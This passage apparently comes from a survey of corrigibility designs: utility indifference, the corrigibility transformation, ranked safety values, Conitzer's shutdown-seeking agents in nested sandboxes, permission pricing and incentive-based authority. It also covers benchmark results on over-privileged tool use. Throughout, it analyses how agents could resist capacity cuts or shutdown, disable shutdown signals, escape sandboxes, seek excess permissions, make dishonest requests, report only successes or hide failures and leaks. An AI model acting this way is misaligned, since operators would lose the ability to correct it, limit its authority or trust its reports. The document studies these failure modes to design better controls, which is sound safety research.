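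But fixed weights can also mislead the agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that the agent's choices can depend heavily on what it expects in very unlikely cases, which could greatly reduce its performance or make it resist correction. Suppose the query agent can start an enormous job that alarms its operators, who respond with a cut 999 times out of 1,000. The job resolves 200 queries without a cut and 50 with one. Ordinary work resolves 100 queries without a cut and 50 with one, and the chance of a cut is 50%. With equal weights, the agent rates the job at 125 and ordinary work at 75, so it prefers the job, even though the job resolves only about 50 queries on average.

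Thorstad objects that agents often should prefer a longer trajectory because they can do more good in it. In his example, a game lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. Ordinary agents press the button to collect both coins, but neutral agents press it only half the time, no matter how many coins the longer game contains. He compares neutral agents to someone who argues that they would be better off keeping their tax money whether or not they are jailed, and forgets that paying taxes keeps people out of jail.

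Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. Thorstad's objection is also weaker for restrictions, because operators want an agent to ignore its influence over its own level. The random choice is harder to defend, since operators who order a cut don't want chance to decide whether it takes effect. Training would have to teach the agent to leave the level to the operators instead of making all level histories equally likely.

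The number of histories is another obstacle, since eleven levels and ten hourly settings allow almost 26 billion. Designers could group histories by their average level, but the agent would then have a reason to move a cut to hours when it had little to do.

### Accepting a change that the agent could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* turns an ordinary goal into one that accepts updates. The construction works as follows:

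1. At every step, let the agent refuse any update at no cost.
2. For each possible action, predict the total reward under the original goal if the agent takes that action and refuses updates.
3. Make this prediction the agent's whole reward for the step, whether it refuses or accepts.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, if it accepts.

The agent optimizes only for the current step's reward, but the prediction already includes the future. In the test case, the agent could also spend six minutes, the time one query takes, disabling the signal that carries the cut.

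| What the agent does | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Works and refuses the cut | 100 | 100 |
| Works and accepts the cut | 75 | 100 + δ |
| Disables the signal and would refuse | 99 | 99 |
| Disables the signal and would accept | 99 | 99 + δ |

Under the transformed goal, working and accepting is best, because disabling the signal has no advantage over refusing without penalty, and the bonus makes accepting slightly better than refusing.

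An agent at level c that refuses every change can get an expected value of V_c(h), so the transformed agent chooses the same work as an indifferent one. Like the indifferent agent, it ignores cuts it can foresee. But its reward never subtracts one level's value from another's, which makes it less sensitive to prediction errors. If the prediction for full capacity is 10 too high, the estimated values of accepting and refusing a cut both rise by 10. The same error could give an indifferent agent a reason to prevent or cause a cut. The transformed agent might still disable the signal if it overestimated the value of doing so.

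The paper criticises utility indifference for giving an agent a reason to manipulate its own beliefs so that it expects a high reward just before shutdown. The transformed agent can receive its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so changing its beliefs would come too late to affect that reward.

The main difficulty is that refusal has to work. In the paper's own example, an agent that can't ignore a stop request does best by giving up some reward to unplug the off switch. Likewise, if the query agent's refusal had no effect, disabling the signal would be worth 99 and ordinary work only 75. Operators would therefore have to let the agent prevent the cut by refusing, then rely on δ to keep it from refusing. They could instead predict the reward as if a refusal would work, but a level value is calculated the same way, so the design would then closely resemble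 utility indifference.

Restoring the agent's capacity raises another problem. With five hours left at half capacity, refusing more capacity is worth 25 and accepting it is worth 50. The basic version assigns accepting a value of 25 + δ, so the agent accepts but doesn't plan for the extra capacity. For updates that change an agent's abilities as well as its goal, the paper offers a variant that uses the higher of the two predictions. This gives the agent a reason to seek capacity. It expects 37.5 if it has an even chance of being restored, but 49 if it can spend six minutes on a request that makes restoration certain. It would have the same reason to make a dishonest request if that worked better.

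The transformation does more to address helpers than utility indifference does. The agent can refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and an update to a helper needs the approval of all the agents above it. A penalty discourages the agent from creating helpers outside this system. But designers must know which actions create such helpers, and a large penalty gives the agent a strong reason to look for one they missed.

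The paper tests the transformation in two grid worlds. In one, the agent must cross tiles that may shut it down to reach a goal. Some tiles carry proper commands and others improper ones, and the agent can disable either kind. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the improper tiles, as intended. Ordinary agents almost never did this, nor did agents that received an extra reward for updates or had to accept proper updates.

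In the other grid world, the agent earns rewards for ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent still accepted updates and came closest to behaving as if none would come. Giving agents a large reward for being updated also worked well, but those agents often walked past ripe fruit to get themselves updated. Neither experiment changed the agent's capacity.

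### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five objectives. From most to least important, they are:

1. deferring to the human,
2. keeping the off switch working,
3. telling the truth,
4. avoiding side effects that close off future options,
5. doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer.

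In the basic model, the agent can act at once, wait for approval or switch itself off. The paper proves that the agent's best policy is always to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch working. If the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans badly, the probability of a failure is at most Cε, where ε measures the errors and C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins between the weights. With margins of 3, 5 and 0.5, C is about 2.5, mostly because of the smallest margin. An error of 0.01 then gives a failure probability of at most about 2.5%. Multiplying all the weights by ten would widen the margins, but it would also magnify the errors in the learned objectives.

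For a dial, deference could mean staying within the recorded level and accepting any change to it. The query agent would still count the 25 lost queries as a loss, but it would accept the cut because blocking it would violate a more important objective. This is close to the approach that Soares and colleagues rejected, since the agent still has a reason to look for forms of resistance that the objectives don't cover. For example, the truthfulness objective requires every sentence the agent says to be true, but the agent could satisfy it and still discourage a cut by reporting only its successes.

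The side-effects objective may close this gap. One of its suggested components penalises the agent for changing the chance that someone switches it off, compared with what would happen if it did nothing. Designers could extend this component to every restriction level, which would discourage the selective report but also honest requests for restoration. Without the extension, the agent has a reason to ask for the capacity it needs and must tell the truth when it does, so designers have to decide whether preventing the selective report matters more to them than preserving honest requests.

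### Shutdown as the agent's goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an agent the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button just outside the inner one. Developers make the inner sandbox deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can use it to get out quickly and reach the button. For instance, if they worry about unrestricted web access, they can set up a web page that shuts the agent down when it visits. An agent without such abilities can't reach the button, so it does its work.

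Conitzer describes an AI's abilities as a list of numbers and compares two lists component by component, much as Tu and Tu compare permissions. An informal theorem states that developers will never create a dangerous AI if four conditions hold:

- For every dangerous list of abilities, a strictly lower list is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between the two before they try anything stronger.
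- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and presents them mainly to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof.

The design handles the cut in the test case poorly. If computing time helps the agent find a way to get shut down, half capacity makes that goal harder to reach, so the agent has a reason to resist the cut and seek the restoration. Conitzer also suggests promising the agent a shutdown in return for good work. If the operators promised one after 50 queries, the query agent would need five hours at full capacity and ten at half, so it would resist the cut. Designers could make a lower capacity level the main goal instead of shutdown, but the agent would then try to bring about cuts and prevent restorations.

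The theorem suggests restoring capacity in steps. Suppose an agent can escape the inner sandbox at a capacity of 0.6 and becomes dangerous at 0.8. If operators stop at 0.7, an agent that works as intended will shut itself down there, which warns them of the problem. Operators who raise capacity straight from 0.5 to 1 miss that warning.

Conitzer worries that developers might respond to such a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, which would defeat the purpose. The agent might also waste time on escape attempts. To this second concern, Conitzer replies that developers can set up the task so that an agent does best by giving up after a short while, and that companies will want agents that make such decisions well.

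### Putting a price on permissions

An indifferent agent ignores how much authority it has. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose that the agent take it into account instead. The agent starts with a few permissions and can request more within limits that its owner sets. Each extra permission uses up part of a budget for every minute the agent holds it. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a resource.

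A multiplier raises these prices as the agent approaches a dangerous combination of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change things outside. The multiplier is 1.5 if the session has one of the three and 3 if it has two. Under the hard ceiling, the system refuses any permission that would add the third, whatever the budget. A property stays with the session after the permission behind it expires, because the agent may still remember what it read. Repeated requests also raise the price.

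Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the prices with a coding agent that has to repair a failing build in a public repository. The agent has already seen untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing adds the second property, which raises the price to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for six more at a slightly higher price of 14, using 93 units in all. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset would have used 240. The figures come from a short simulation with illustrative parameters, and Parkinson and colleagues stress that they are not an empirical result.

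In the test case, the operators could halve the rate at which the budget refills. Nothing compensates the agent for this, so it still has a reason to prevent the cut. The design relies on a separate system that issues the credentials and withdraws them whatever the agent does. Many cuts also happen automatically, because read permission lasts at most 60 minutes and write permission at most 20, so the agent has no decision to influence until it wants a renewal.

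Prices handle requests for capacity better than utility indifference does. An indifferent agent had no reason to request the database that would have cut its eight-hour job to one hour. An agent that weighs the price against the time saved would request it whenever saving seven hours was worth more to it than the price. But Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, so the price has to be part of what the agent maximises. Prices also make an unmetered machine or a forgotten password more attractive, because using either takes nothing from the budget.

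Current agents often take more authority than they need. In a study cited by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. The study used ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues used the same scenarios in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* to test whether telling agents about privilege helps. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

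They tested eight models. Some runs added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", some added an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, and some added both. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show the general pattern:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying all standard ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
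| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the model usually tried all three standard tools once and then used a powerful one anyway. When it was also given the instruction, it more often retried a standard tool. The content of the labels mattered, because labels showing response times instead of privilege didn't reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, and in DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised it from 18.6% to 30.7%.

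The combination wasn't best for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished without a powerful tool in 30.0% of scenarios with the instruction alone and 20.0% with both. It often tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Llama-3.1-8B used powerful tools less with labels, but its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it called tools that didn't exist.

A temporary error resembles an unannounced restriction, and several models responded to such errors by turning to more powerful tools. Without these errors, two of the smaller models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. However, the experiment doesn't test how agents behave when using a powerful tool draws on a limited budget, since they had no budget and could ignore the labels.

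### Authority as a reward for good work

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) takes almost the opposite approach from utility indifference. Su proposes a system for personal assistants that run for months, in which an agent earns more computing time, memory and authority through verified success and can lose them through poor results. Su counts something as an incentive only if it changes what the agent can do or what it receives, which excludes a promotion that makes no difference to the agent. Utility indifference aims to ensure that no change of level makes a difference to the agent.

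For example, suppose a verified success earns an agent a bonus of 10, and the operators verify half of all outcomes. Working hard uses up 3 and succeeds 90% of the time, while working carelessly uses up 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The agent expects 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 1.5 per task from working hard and 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 2 from working carelessly, so it does better by being careless. Su's remedy is to withdraw the bonus permanently after a verified failure. By Su's formula, this works if the agent gives each future task at least (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25 times the weight of the one before. The formula is optimistic because it leaves out the risk that a hard-working agent, which still fails 10% of the time, loses its bonus too.

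If a correction term compensated the agent for its lost bonuses, the threat would disappear and the agent would be careless again. Without the correction, the agent has a reason to hide its failures or keep its operators from demoting it. Su recognises that such a system has to limit incentives for self-preservation. Better checking can make the threat unnecessary. If the operators verified every outcome, hard work would be worth 6 per task and carelessness 5, so they could keep the bonus for good work and still make the agent indifferent to changes in its capacity.

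Su's evidence doesn't yet show that agents work harder to keep their authority. In 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks, motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the price, but this shows only that resources help. In a separate simulation, the full system reduced the share of claimed successes that were false from 33.3% to 11.5%, but Su had programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives.

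### Should an agent be indifferent at all?

Every design so far tries to keep the agent from influencing its own restrictions, or at least from doing so improperly. Thorstad's exception for agents that encourage their own shutdown to avert a catastrophe raises the question of whether influence is always bad. He also argues that a request to shut down gives the agent information. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it found on the street, but prefer to drop it once its owner asks. An agent that learns that people want to stop it should think it more likely that continuing will do harm, and if it cares about that harm, it may come to prefer shutdown.

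Correction terms cancel this preference. Suppose the query agent discovers a 5% chance that its open connections are leaking customer data, which would do 5,000 points of harm. It can't close the connections itself, but a cut to half capacity would close half of them and halve the harm. At full capacity it expects 100 − 250 = −150, and at half capacity 50 − 125 = −75. Without a correction, it gains 75 from a cut, so it has a good reason to warn its operators. The correction for the cut is −150 − (−75) = −75, which cancels that gain. If warning them takes even a minute, the indifferent agent does better by staying silent.

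The argument assumes that the agent's reward function counts the leak and gives it roughly the right weight. If the reward function counts only resolved queries, an uncorrected agent has a reason to hide the leak, because it would lose 50 from a cut. The correction removes this bad motive, just as it removes a good motive from an agent with the right goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes a similar point about agents that defer because they treat a shutdown request as evidence of what people want. Such agents must already be trying to serve human preferences, and nobody knows how to ensure that in general.

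To keep the good motive, designers might compensate the agent for changes that hurt it and deduct nothing for changes that help, but this would again let the agent gain from repeated cuts and restorations. A separate reward for accurate warnings avoids this problem, as long as the agent receives the same amount whether or not the operators respond with a cut.
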